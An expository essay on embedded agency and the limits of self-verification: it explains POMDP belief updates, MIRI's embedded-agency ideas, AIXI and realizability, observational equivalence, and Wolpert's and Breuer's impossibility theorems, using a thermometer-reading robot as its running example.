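# Embedded agents and the limits of checking one's own measurements

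## Agents that are part of the world they measure

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it observes and acts on. People and robots are embedded agents. The idealised agents of decision theory and much of machine learning are dualistic, meaning that they sit outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels for observations and actions. The difference matters when an agent checks its own measurements, because an embedded agent's sensors, memory and reasoning are part of the world it is trying to know. Any check it carries out uses some of these parts to examine others. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have asked whether such an agent can justify its confidence in what it observes, and the answer depends on what it wants to check.

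For example, a robot in a closed room might have to find the room's temperature using a thermometer, a memory chip that stores past readings, and a program that turns the readings into an estimate. The thermometer responds to its own temperature, which matches the air's only after heat has flowed between them, and the robot's motor also warms the thermometer. The memory chip stores each reading as a pattern of electric charge, which leaks faster when the room is hot. The program runs on a processor that gives off heat, so computing the estimate slightly changes the room's temperature. A complete description of the room would have to include the thermometer, the memory chip and the program as well as the air and the walls.

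### The dualistic picture

The usual model of an agent with imperfect sensors is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, an idea that *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to work by Åström in 1965. In the version that *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) sets out, it has these components:

- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
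- an observation rule O(o | s′, a), the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′;
- a reward for each action in each state, and an initial probability distribution over states.

Observation is partial because the signal depends on the state but does not determine it. The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

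b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum runs over all the states s the agent might previously have been in, and the divisor makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the room is either warm or cold and stays that way, the thermometer is right 90% of the time, and the robot initially considers warm and cold equally likely. One reading of "warm" raises its belief in a warm room to 0.9. A second raises it to about 0.988 if the errors of the two readings are independent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that exact calculation becomes infeasible in large problems. When the agent can compute the belief, though, it contains everything in the past that bears on the best choice of action.

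The model makes strong assumptions in the robot's favor. The robot knows the observation rule, and its belief is not part of the set of states. Nothing that happens in the room can therefore damage the belief, and the robot always updates it as specified.

The state can also include the robot's hardware, so that it lists the room's temperature, the thermometer's condition, the memory's contents and the processor's condition. The thermometer is the easiest part of the hardware to model. Its condition becomes another unknown, the observation rule takes both the temperature and that condition as inputs, and the robot can hold joint beliefs about the two. Formally, the model is still a POMDP with a larger state space.

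Memory poses a harder problem because the update formula takes the old belief as an input, and in a physical robot that belief exists only as a pattern of charge. If heat flips a bit in the pattern, the room has changed the robot's belief without any observation, and the formula has no term for this. The better policies in a POMDP depend on the history of observations and actions, but the robot has only a record, which is the part of its present physical state that carries the result of a measurement. The room can also change how the program runs, because the actual update is whatever the processor computes, and the processor is a warm object in the room.

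### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) named this situation and gave its best-known illustration. Demski and Garrabrant, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies the theory of advanced AI, contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change him. Emmy lives inside the environment she acts on and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. She is smaller than her environment, has no well-defined input and output channels, and can reason about herself and change herself.

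Much of their essay concerns how Emmy could choose between actions, but the lack of clean channels is already a problem for measurement. It is not obvious whether the robot's observation takes place at the tip of the thermometer, in the wire, or in the memory cell where the number appears. Heat from the processor also reaches the thermometer, though a designer would not list this as an action. An embedded agent may also alter its own inputs on purpose, which Alexei cannot do.

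The other difficulty is size. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues that an agent that models its environment in every detail must also model itself in every detail, so its self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. The physicist Thomas Breuer stated a related limit exactly for observers who measure a system they belong to. *Embedded World-Models* also describes a gap between what an agent finds by introspection and what a physical theory describes. The robot may find by introspection that a certain variable holds the value 22, while its physical hypothesis about the room is stated in terms of charges and molecules. To connect the two, the robot needs what MIRI calls a "bridging hypothesis", which in this case is that particular memory cells are the variable and that their pattern of charge counts as 22.

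Such a bridge is a background assumption that an agent must make to read a record as information about the world. An agent could weigh several rival bridges against each other, but it would still need some way to read the evidence while doing so. MIRI leaves open whether dividing the problem into introspection, physics and a bridge between them is the right approach.

### When the true world is missing from the hypotheses

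One might hope that an agent could start with very broad hypotheses, its own hardware included, and let experience sort them out. For dualistic agents there is a theorem to this effect. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, restate it for an agent that assigns a prior weight w to each hypothesis about its environment. After action a and percept e (an observation together with a reward), a hypothesis ν gets the new weight

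w(ν | history, a, e) = w(ν | history) × ν(e | history, a) / ξ(e | history, a)

Here ξ is the agent's own prediction, the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. If the true environment μ has positive prior weight, then with probability one the agent's predictions of its whole future converge to the true probabilities.

The average ξ contains the truth, μ, as one of its terms, with weight w(μ), so it never assigns a sequence of percepts less than w(μ) times the sequence's true probability. As a result, the agent's total prediction loss has a ceiling that grows with log(1/w(μ)). The ceiling is about ten bits if the truth starts with a weight of one in a thousand, and there is no ceiling if it starts with weight zero. The requirement that the truth start with a nonzero weight is called realizability, or the "grain of truth".

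AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the most ambitious agent of this type. Its hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities a computer program can approximate ever more closely from below, and it gives simpler ones more weight. It picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted average of these hypotheses. This class of hypotheses assumes very little about the world, but it excludes AIXI's own behaviour, because finding the best action is a harder computation than any environment in the class can perform. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and the theorem no longer applies.

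Adding the missing hypothesis does not help. In the two-player case that Meulemans and colleagues work through, adding the first player's policy to the second player's list of hypotheses changes the second player's beliefs, and therefore its best policy. This new policy may be missing from the first player's list.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so that its hypotheses describe agent and environment together. They call it Joint AIXI and test it in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability Joint AIXI assigns to this repetition does not converge to 1.

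The result is weaker than it sounds. In the proof, an adversary picks the actions, the sequence has to be uncomputable, and Joint AIXI might never act that way on its own. Rescaling its predictions so that they sum to one also restores learning in every deterministic environment of the class. The proof does show that making the hypotheses more inclusive is not enough to preserve the old guarantee.

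MIRI notes that even without realizability, a Bayesian agent never does much worse at prediction than the best hypothesis it holds. But its probabilities may fail to match frequencies, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad. The last failure is the most serious for the robot, because it predicts the thermometer's reading, while the room's temperature is a hidden quantity. The robot could predict the readings very well and still be wrong about the room's temperature the whole time.

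One known repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. It answers at random where a definite answer would produce a paradox. Agents with access to one can have hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues use this construction, and one of their own, to build embedded agents whose hypotheses include the true world, so that convergence holds again. They state that they leave aside the possibility that the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy. This is reasonable in a study of how agents predict one another, but it excludes the robot's problem, because a room that can corrupt the robot's memory chip can modify the agent. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modeled a fully embedded agent, treating it as nothing more than bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth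 and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions can serve as a useful theory of intelligence.

Unlike AIXI, a real robot is computable. If physics is computable, so is a room with the robot in it. The robot's true world would then be on AIXI's list of computable worlds, but the robot cannot hold that list.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make this limit precise in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment is a computation that can simulate any other and follows the same local rule everywhere. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of such a grid, with some cells as inputs, some as outputs and the rest as internal state. They prove that when the input cells are exactly the boundary through which the surroundings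 influence the internal state, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). So the dualistic picture can be correct for an embedded agent, but only if the agent is physically built to meet this condition. The robot does not meet it if heat can reach the memory chip by some route other than the thermometer.

The same paper shows that the size of an agent's internal state space limits its capacity. An eight-bit memory has 256 possible configurations. On a constant input, it must return to an earlier one within 256 steps and then repeat itself, so it cannot track a 300-step cycle in the room. Lewandowski and colleagues add two limits on observation. An agent built out of cells has a minimum size and cannot read arbitrarily small parts of its world, and the world may go through several steps during one step of the agent.

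A small agent's hypotheses could still include the truth. Laws can be short (the rule of the Game of Life fits in a sentence), so an agent might well store the correct laws and starting state of its universe, but it could not work out their consequences. MIRI grants this possibility but observes that it is not what knowing something usually means for a Bayesian, who is supposed to know everything that follows from a hypothesis. This matters because the update formula needs a probability for the next percept from each hypothesis, and the agent cannot get one from a true hypothesis that it cannot run.

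### Observational equivalence

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the robot overcomes all this: the true world is on its list, and its memory and program work perfectly. There remains a limit that owes nothing to size or computing power. Write the weight update once for a hypothesis h1 and once for a hypothesis h2, and divide. The average ξ cancels, and over any run of observations what remains is

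P(h1 | observations, policy) / P(h2 | observations, policy) = [P(observations | h1, policy) / P(observations | h2, policy)] × [P(h1) / P(h2)]

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give every possible observation the same probability whatever the agent does. In symbols, P(observations | h1, policy) = P(observations | h2, policy) for every policy. The likelihood ratio is then always one, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds.

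Let h1 be that the room is at 22 degrees and the thermometer is accurate, and let h2 be that the room is at 20 and the thermometer reads two degrees high. Assume that nothing else about the robot responds to temperature. If the robot starts out nine to one in favour of h1, it is still at nine to one after a million readings of 22. The readings rule out other hypotheses, such as a room at 15 degrees with an accurate thermometer, and averaging them removes random noise, but the robot cannot use them to tell whether the thermometer reads two degrees high. The convergence theorem does not help, because it concerns predictions of percepts, and h1 and h2 predict the same ones. If h2 is true, the robot therefore keeps a false hypothesis at 90% indefinitely, even though the true one is among those it considers.

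"For every policy" is a strong condition, so action can help. If the robot can dip its thermometer into melting ice, h1 predicts a reading of 0 and h2 predicts a reading of 2, so one dip distinguishes them. But a third hypothesis, that the thermometer reads two degrees high and the ice is salty enough to be at −2, also predicts a reading of 0. To rule it out, the robot needs another test or an assumption about the ice.

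Embedding changes the principle in one way that helps the agent. The formula above takes the policy as given, so the agent's own actions carry no information. In the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, a hypothesis also assigns probabilities to the agent's actions, so each action shifts the weights just as a percept does. If an overheated processor makes the robot hesitate, the hesitation is evidence that the processor is hot. Two hypotheses are then equivalent only if they give the same probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations, so fewer pairs are equivalent. To benefit from this, however, the robot must also have a correct account of how heat affects its behaviour.

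### Sensor, record and inference

In the offset example, only the thermometer was in doubt. Verification from inside means establishing that a record matches what it records, using only the agent's own observations, actions and reasoning. For the robot, this involves three different objects.

The sensor is sound if its reading matches the room's temperature when the robot takes it. The two-degree offset is therefore a fault in the sensor.

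The record is sound if the memory still holds the value that the sensor delivered. A thermometer can correctly report 20, which is 10100 in binary, and a single flipped bit in memory can change it to 11100, which is 28. A better thermometer would not prevent this, and a program that correctly averages the stored values will still return a wrong answer.

The inference is sound if the robot's estimate is the one its records support, given its assumptions. The robot that reached 0.988 after two readings assumed that their errors were independent. If both errors came from one stuck component, the second reading added nothing and the right figure was still 0.9, even though the thermometer was as reliable as specified and the memory was intact.

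The robot's thermometer, memory and program also differ in what it must rely on to check them. To test its thermometer, the robot must compare stored readings and draw a conclusion, which relies on both its memory and its program. To test its memory, it can compare two copies of a value, which requires no thermometer but does require a program that compares correctly. To test its program, it can compute a sum whose answer is already stored, which relies on the memory that holds the answer and the processor that compares the two numbers.

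## Wolpert's proof that no device can infer its own conclusions

When the robot tests its program on a sum with a known answer, the verdict "the sum came out right" is also an output of the program. A further test could check that verdict, but it would end in a verdict of its own. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved that every device has a similar limit. However much a device can find out about the world, it can never have a guarantee that its own conclusion is right.

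### Worldlines, setups and conclusions

The proof starts from a set U of worldlines. A worldline u is a complete history of a universe, from beginning to end, that obeys the laws of physics. Every physical quantity is a function of u, because a full history fixes the value of everything in it, including the temperature of a given room at noon. A measuring device is part of the universe too, so two functions of u can describe it:

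- the setup function X(u), which gives the device's configuration, including the question it has to answer;
- the conclusion function Y(u), which gives the device's answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one worldline.

The definition includes no sensor and no program. Whatever happens between setup and conclusion is part of the worldline.

Let Γ(u) be the quantity that the device is supposed to find out, with at least two possible values. A probe of Γ is a yes/no question about one of those values. Formally, it is a function f that equals +1 when Γ has the value in question and −1 when it does not. The device weakly infers Γ if, for every probe f, there is a setup x such that

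Y(u) = f(Γ(u)) in every worldline u where X(u) = x.

In other words, for each value Γ could have, some configuration of the device guarantees a correct answer to the question "does Γ have this value?"

For example, suppose that U contains only four worldlines. The room is either hot or cold, and the device asks either "hot?" or "cold?".

| Worldline | Setup X | Room Γ | Conclusion Y |
|---|---|---|---|
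| u1 | hot? | hot | +1 |
| u2 | hot? | cold | −1 |
| u3 | cold? | hot | −1 |
| u4 | cold? | cold | +1 |

The temperature has two probes. With the setup "hot?", the device answers yes in u1 and no in u2, so it is right in both worldlines. With the setup "cold?", it is right in u3 and u4. The device therefore weakly infers the temperature.

This depends on which worldlines U contains. Suppose we add a fifth, in which a fault makes the device answer "hot?" with yes in a cold room. The device no longer infers the temperature, because the setup "hot?" no longer guarantees a correct answer. Yet X and Y have the same values in the fifth worldline as in u1, so the device's question and answer do not reveal the fault. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, states that U embodies any prior knowledge the agent relies on when it claims to observe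 something. The claim that the robot's thermometer works is a background assumption of this type, and it enters the mathematics through the choice of U, before the robot takes any reading.

The definition also doesn't restrict the order of events in time, so it covers devices that predict tomorrow's temperature, read today's or recall yesterday's. Wolpert treats recall in more physical detail in his work on memory and entropy.

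### The question that defeats a device

Now let the device try to infer Y, its own conclusion. Y has two values and so two probes. The identity probe, f(Y) = Y, asks whether the conclusion is yes. Every setup answers it correctly, since Y always equals Y. The negation probe, f(Y) = −Y, asks whether the conclusion is no. A correct answer to it would require a setup x such that

Y(u) = −Y(u) in every worldline u where X(u) = x.

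But Y is either +1 or −1, and neither equals its own negative, so no such setup exists. Therefore no device weakly infers its own conclusion.

Adding a third setup to the table, "is your answer no?", would not help. If the device answers yes, its answer is not no, so it is wrong. If it answers no, its answer is no, so it should have said yes. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* compares this to deciding whether the sentence "This statement is false" is true. The proof is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Turing's halting theorem, and Löb's theorem, which concerns trust in one's own proofs.

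The device can be bound to get a question wrong even if the question doesn't mention the device. Suppose a lamp in the room lights up shortly after the device concludes yes and stays dark if it concludes no. The correct answer to "Will the lamp be dark?" is always −Y, so the device always gets it wrong. Wolpert gives a more general version for a deterministic universe. Under the laws of physics, each state the universe could be in at the moment when the device's answer is yes leads to a particular state at noon. The device will also be wrong if asked whether the universe at noon will be outside the set of these later states. An embedded device's conclusions have physical effects, so some facts about its surroundings are also facts about its conclusions.

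Wolpert points out that more information does not help either, since the device fails even if someone writes the correct answer into its program beforehand or if it gives its "prediction" after the event. The theorem therefore limits the intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in the early nineteenth century, which knows every force and position in nature and can calculate the entire future. If this intellect is part of the universe, there is at least one question about the future that it cannot answer reliably. Adding a second intellect to answer that question, and an overseer to pick the right intellect for each question, does not remove the limit. The overseer and the two intellects form a single device with a setup and a conclusion, and Wolpert notes that the proof applies to this device as well.

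The proof holds even if the device knows the starting state exactly, so it does not depend on chaos, which makes prediction hard by amplifying small errors in that state. It does not depend on quantum uncertainty either, because it works in a classical, deterministic universe with finitely many states. Computing power is also irrelevant, because the definition does not specify how the device gets from its setup to its conclusion. Even a machine that could solve Turing's halting problem would still need Y to equal −Y to infer its own conclusion. Unlike the memory limits that Lewandowski and colleagues describe, this limit does not become less severe as an agent grows.

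The theorem allows a device to check its past conclusions. Wolpert counts one computer at two different times as two devices, so the robot at noon may well be able to infer what it concluded at eleven. But it cannot infer the conclusion it is reaching at noon. However many times the robot checks itself, none of the checks covers the conclusion of the last one.

### Two devices that check each other

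An obvious remedy is to have a second device check the first. In Wolpert's terms, one device infers another if it weakly infers the other's conclusion. Two devices are distinguishable if, for every setup of the first and every setup of the second, some worldline contains both, so the setup of one never restricts the setup of the other. Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other.

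Suppose two distinguishable devices could infer each other. Because the first infers the second, it has a setup x1 for the identity probe of Y2, which guarantees that Y1 = Y2. Because the second infers the first, it has a setup x2 for the negation probe of Y1, which guarantees that Y2 = −Y1. The devices are distinguishable, so some worldline contains both x1 and x2. In that worldline Y1 = Y2 = −Y1, which is impossible.

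Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid. Each location holds a purple particle and a yellow particle, and each particle has a spin that points up or down. The locations play the part of worldlines. The purple device's setup is the row and its conclusion is the purple spin, while the yellow device's setup is the column and its conclusion is the yellow spin. A grid with two rows and two columns is enough to show the conflict:

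| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | purple up, yellow up | purple down, yellow down |
| Row 2 | purple up, yellow down | purple down, yellow up |

In row 1 the two spins always match, so with that setup the purple device correctly answers "is yellow up?". In row 2 they are always opposite, so there it correctly answers "is yellow down?". The purple device therefore infers the yellow one. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, the spins would have to always match in one column and always be opposite in another. But every column crosses rows 1 and 2, so it contains both a match and a mismatch. Adding rows or columns to the grid would not change this.

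A second robot could watch the first robot's display and always report the first's conclusions correctly. But if people can configure the two robots independently, the first cannot also be guaranteed to report the second's conclusions correctly. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others, and none of the others can infer it.

This result requires the two devices to be configured independently. If a single switch configured both, x1 and x2 might never occur together, and the contradiction would not arise. Wolpert also shows that three devices can form a ring in which each infers the next, even when each pair is distinguishable. For example, suppose each device has a switch, and its conclusion agrees with the next device's when the switch is at 0 and disagrees when it is at 1. The number of disagreements around a ring of yes/no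 answers must be even, so the ring can exist if the laws of physics allow only an even number of switches at 1. Any two switches can still be set freely, but they then fix the third. If all three were free, someone could set exactly one to 1, and the ring would be impossible.

Inferring what a device concluded is also different from judging whether it was right. To study the second, Wolpert adds a function that specifies which question a device is meant to answer. A checker corrects such a device if the checker has at least one setup in which its conclusion is yes exactly when the device's answer is right. In the four-worldline example, a second robot with a sound thermometer could do this by comparing the first robot's answer with the room's temperature. But for every checker there is some device that it does not correct. Wolpert proves this by constructing a device whose answer always copies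 the checker's verdict. The device's question also depends on that verdict, so that its answer is right when the verdict is "wrong" and wrong when the verdict is "right". The checker's verdict on this device is therefore always mistaken.

Someone testing an instrument may also want to know how it behaves at every setting. Wolpert defines strong inference for this purpose. One device strongly infers another if, for every setup of the second and every probe of the second's conclusion, the first has a setup that forces the second into that setup and answers the probe correctly. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. If they could, the second would have a setup that guarantees Y2 = −Y1, and the first could force the second into that setup while guaranteeing Y1 = Y2, which is a contradiction. The argument only requires the second device to weakly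 infer the first, so if one device strongly infers another, the second cannot even weakly infer the first.

### How much this rules out

Despite these theorems, for any single quantity there is a device that infers it, as long as U has at least three worldlines. The construction selects some worldlines across which the quantity takes at least two different values, and leaves out at least one worldline. Each selected worldline gets its own setup, and the device answers "no" in all of them and "yes" everywhere else. Whatever value the device is asked about, the quantity has a different value in at least one selected worldline, so configuring the device for that worldline makes "no" the correct answer.

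This is a trivial way to succeed, but it shows that for every physical quantity, some possible device can infer it. Each device has some quantity that it cannot infer, but a different device may infer that quantity easily. In the four-worldline example, the device is always right about the room, and its conclusion is a number that a second device could read.

The quantity a device cannot infer may also have no practical interest. Wolpert says the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want a device to infer particular quantities, not all of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that this kind of constraint on prediction "always seemed pretty obvious to me", but he allowed that it is often useful to state an idea's assumptions formally and work out what follows. I think the formal version adds something, because it is not obvious beforehand that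 the constraint also applies to observation and memory, or that it prevents two independent devices from checking each other.

Weak inference also requires a correct answer in every worldline with the chosen setup, so a thermometer that errs in one worldline out of a million may fail the definition, even though most people would still trust it.

Wolpert therefore also considers devices that are right only with some probability. He assigns a probability to every worldline. For each probe f, he takes the highest expected value of Y × f(Γ) that any setup gives. This product is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. The device's accuracy is the average of these expected values over all the probes. A device that is always right has an accuracy of 1, and one that answers each of two probes by tossing a fair coin has an accuracy of 0.

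Probability does not weaken the first theorem. A device used to infer its own conclusion scores +1 on the identity probe and −1 on the negation probe, whatever the probabilities are. Its accuracy is therefore 0, the lowest possible for a quantity with two values.

For two devices, the outcome depends on how their setups are related. Suppose that each device has two setups, that the setups are statistically independent, and that each is equally likely. If ε1 is the first device's accuracy about the second, and ε2 the second's about the first, then

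ε1 × ε2 ≤ 1/4.

For example, both accuracies can be 1/2. Each device then answers one question about the other perfectly and does no better than chance on the opposite question, so it is right 75% of the time on average over the two. If one device is perfectly accurate about the other, the second device's accuracy about the first can be at most 1/4.

Distinguishability alone does not give this protection. Wolpert constructs two distinguishable devices whose accuracies about each other can both be arbitrarily close to 1. In one version, both devices are in their first setup 94% of the time, and their conclusions agree. In the remaining 6%, at least one device is in its second setup, and their conclusions disagree. For either device, being in the first setup is strong evidence of agreement and being in the second guarantees disagreement, so each has an accuracy of about 0.98. The combinations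 of setups that produce the contradiction still exist, but they are rare. Two devices can therefore check each other very well if their setups are strongly correlated, and the second theorem is no obstacle to a robot that needs only high reliability.

### Weak inference and knowledge

The device that always arranges to answer no suggests that weak inference is too generous a definition to capture knowledge. Wolpert acknowledges that a device counts as inferring something even when it is right by accident, and proposes a stricter notion called physical knowledge. Let W be a set of worldlines, such as those in which the sky is blue. To know that the sky is blue throughout W, a device must weakly infer the sky's colour. Within W, it must also answer yes to "is it blue?" and no to the same question about every other colour.

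This notion differs from ordinary knowledge in that a device can know a fact without knowing everything that follows from it. Suppose a thermometer always answers "is it ten degrees?" correctly. When the answer is yes, a person can infer that the temperature is above freezing. The thermometer may still not physically know this, because it would have to answer "is it above freezing?" correctly in every worldline with the relevant setup, including those outside W. Its answer to the original question is no at both five degrees and minus five, so it cannot distinguish the two. Wolpert regards this as an advantage, because many formal theories of knowledge imply that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

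However, even physical knowledge may be too easy to achieve. Imagine a video camera that only records images of someone at home. Suppose the person's sleepiness, on a scale from 0 to 255, can always be worked out from the image, and the brightness of the top-left pixel varies freely over the same scale. Let X be that pixel's brightness at noon, and treat a brightness of 100 as the question "is the sleepiness level 100?". Let Y be +1 if the brightness equals the sleepiness level that a perfect analyst would work out from the image, and −1 otherwise. The camera then weakly infers sleepiness, because every question has a setup that guarantees the right answer. It also meets the conditions for physical knowledge, because among the worldlines where the level is 100, Y is +1 for the question about 100 and −1 for every other question.

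Yet the camera has only stored a picture. Someone outside the universe supplied the rule for recognising a sleepy face when they defined Y. A similar trick seems to work for a rock on the moon, which Wolpert wanted his account to exclude. If one of the rock's crystals can be in either of two states regardless of the light, we can let that state be the question and define Y by comparing that state with the rock's temperature. So weak inference is at best necessary for knowledge, not sufficient. Using the definition to find out what a machine knows would credit the machine with far too much.

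The generous definition of weak inference makes the impossibility theorems stronger, because a device fails to infer its own conclusion even when we may choose X and Y as cleverly as we like and count lucky answers as successes. If knowing something requires weakly inferring it, then a device cannot know anything it cannot weakly infer, and adding further conditions for knowledge could only make the task harder.

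A critic of the theorems would have to argue instead that knowledge does not require weak inference. I find this objection more promising. Weak inference requires a guarantee, which ordinary knowledge of a room's temperature does not seem to need. It also requires the device to answer every probe through the same output Y. But someone who has just said "yes" normally knows what they said, even though they could not have used that "yes" to answer truthfully whether they were saying "no".

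## Breuer's theorem on observers who measure the system they belong to

Even if the robot has full access to its own present state, including every bit in its memory chip, it cannot distinguish all the present states of the room it is in. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that this limit applies to any observer contained in the system it measures. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or at random. Unlike Wolpert's result, which depends on asking a device about its own answers, the theorem rests on the relation between a whole and one of its parts at a single moment.

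### The proof

Call the larger system the whole and the observer the apparatus. The proof uses two maps between their states:

- The restriction R(s) is the state of the apparatus when the whole is in state s. In a classical system, it is what remains of a full description of the whole after deleting everything that isn't about the apparatus.
- The inference I(a) is the set of whole states that the apparatus state a stands for at the end of a measurement. A more precise measurement makes this set smaller.

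It also uses two assumptions. The first, proper inclusion, is that at least two different states of the whole, s and s′, leave the apparatus in the same state, so R(s) = R(s′). This means that something outside the apparatus can vary while the apparatus stays the same.

The second is a consistency condition. Whatever an apparatus state implies about the whole must agree with that apparatus state, so if s belongs to I(a), then R(s) = a. If the robot's memory chip holds 22, its state cannot correctly represent a room in which the chip holds 23, because that record would be false whenever it occurred.

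To distinguish s from s′, the apparatus needs one state a that stands for s but not for s′, and another state a′ that stands for s′ but not for s. By the consistency condition, a = R(s) and a′ = R(s′). But proper inclusion gives R(s) = R(s′), so a = a′. The same state would then both stand for s′ and not stand for it, which is impossible, so the apparatus cannot distinguish s from s′.

The proof does not depend on how the apparatus reached its final state, so the theorem holds regardless of the laws of motion or the quality of the instrument.

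### A two-bit apparatus

The smallest interesting example has an apparatus of two bits and a single bit outside it. We can write the state of the whole as the two apparatus bits, a dot and the outside bit, so 01·1 means the apparatus is in state 01 and the outside bit is 1.

| Apparatus state | Whole states that contain it | Left if the second bit equals the outside bit |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00·0 and 00·1 | 00·0 |
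| 01 | 01·0 and 01·1 | 01·1 |
| 10 | 10·0 and 10·1 | 10·0 |
| 11 | 11·0 and 11·1 | 11·1 |

By the consistency condition, the apparatus state 01 can stand only for the states of the whole in its own row, 01·0 and 01·1. It can stand for both, leaving the outside bit undetermined. It can also stand for 01·1 alone, which is exactly right whenever the whole is in that state, but then no apparatus state can stand for 01·0. The theorem allows an apparatus to identify some states of the whole exactly, but not all.

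A later measurement can separate the two states in a row, so they are not observationally equivalent in the sense that applied to the miscalibrated thermometer. Starting from 01, the apparatus could copy the outside bit into its first bit, ending in 01 if the outside bit was 0 and in 11 if it was 1. But the whole is then in a new state, such as 11·1, which also has a twin, 11·0, with the same apparatus state. Each further measurement also leaves the whole in a state that has a twin.

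### Why a larger memory does not help

In the example, the apparatus has four states and the whole has eight, so there are too few apparatus states for each state of the whole to have its own. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case of the theorem in a similar way: the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. If size were the only reason for the limit, an infinite apparatus might escape it, because an infinite part can have as many states as the whole it belongs to.

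Suppose the apparatus is an endless row of bits, again with one bit outside it. There is now room for a code that gives every state of the whole its own row: write down the outside bit, then the apparatus's own bits after it, each moved one place along. If the apparatus holds 0110… and the outside bit is 1, the code for the whole is 10110…

A problem arises when the apparatus has to hold this code as its record. The record 10110… describes a whole in which the apparatus holds 0110…, but the apparatus holds 10110…, so the record is false. A true record must equal itself with the first bit removed, so its first bit must equal its second, its second must equal its third, and so on. Only the rows of all zeros and all ones meet this condition. There are enough codes for every state of the whole, but nearly all of them misdescribe the apparatus that holds them.

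A cleverer code would fail too. However many states there are, the proof requires only two states of the whole system that share an apparatus state, and changing the outside bit always produces such a pair.

The limit still allows some kinds of self-description. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, shows that a deterministic system able to carry out any computation can contain a complete theory of itself. He uses a theorem about computable functions to construct a program that prints its own description whatever input it receives. This bears on MIRI's argument that a self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, since a system can evidently store a full account of how it works. But the program's description is a fixed text, whereas the state in Breuer's theorem changes from moment to moment and includes things outside the apparatus.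 Svozil adds that even a system with a complete theory of itself cannot in general predict its own behaviour, because of Turing's halting theorem.

### Exact records under a prior constraint

Ordinary instruments seem to do what the theorem forbids. A robot can learn about the air from a thermometer's reading, even though the air is not part of the robot. The apparatus in the two-bit example can do the same if a prior constraint rules out half of the joint states. Suppose a mechanism that never fails has just copied the outside bit into the second bit of the apparatus. The whole must then be in one of the four states in the last column of the table. No two of these share an apparatus state, so proper inclusion fails within this smaller set, and the apparatus records the state of the whole exactly.

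However, the apparatus has not measured the constraint. If the mechanism had failed and left the whole in 01·0, the apparatus would still be in state 01 and would still appear to record an outside bit of 1. The present state of the apparatus therefore does not determine whether its second bit matches the outside bit. The constraint is a background assumption that plays the same role as the choice of possible worldlines in Wolpert's proof.

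The constraint can be probabilistic. If the mechanism errs once in a thousand times and the outside bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then the apparatus state 01 makes it 99.9% probable that the outside bit is 1. That is enough for almost any purpose, but the observer has to get the error rate from somewhere other than the record. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) treats information about an instrument's initial state as a resource. It also counts the details of the measuring interaction as background information that need not be part of the record.

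### Present and past states

Breuer's theorem applies to present states because its consistency condition compares two descriptions of the apparatus at a single moment. Suppose the apparatus is in state 00 at eleven o'clock and the outside bit is 1, and by noon the apparatus has copied the bit and is in state 01. Its state at noon can represent the state of the whole system at eleven, 00·1. This is consistent even though the apparatus was in a different state at eleven, because a record of the past can describe the apparatus before it held that record.

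The endless row of bits shows how recording a past state differs from recording the present one. Suppose that between eleven and noon the apparatus moves every bit in its row one place along and copies the outside bit into the gap at the front. Its row at noon is then a complete and correct record of the whole system at eleven, whatever state the system was in. But if the outside bit can change after it is copied, the row is not a reliable record of the whole system at noon.

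Even so, the past is not always accessible. A finite apparatus has too few states to record every past state of a larger finite whole, so the counting argument does apply there. In the two-bit example, if all eight states were possible at eleven, at least two of them must lead to the same apparatus state at noon. Breuer discussed past states separately in a 1998 paper, *Ignorance of the Own Past*.

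### Two other arguments about self-inspection

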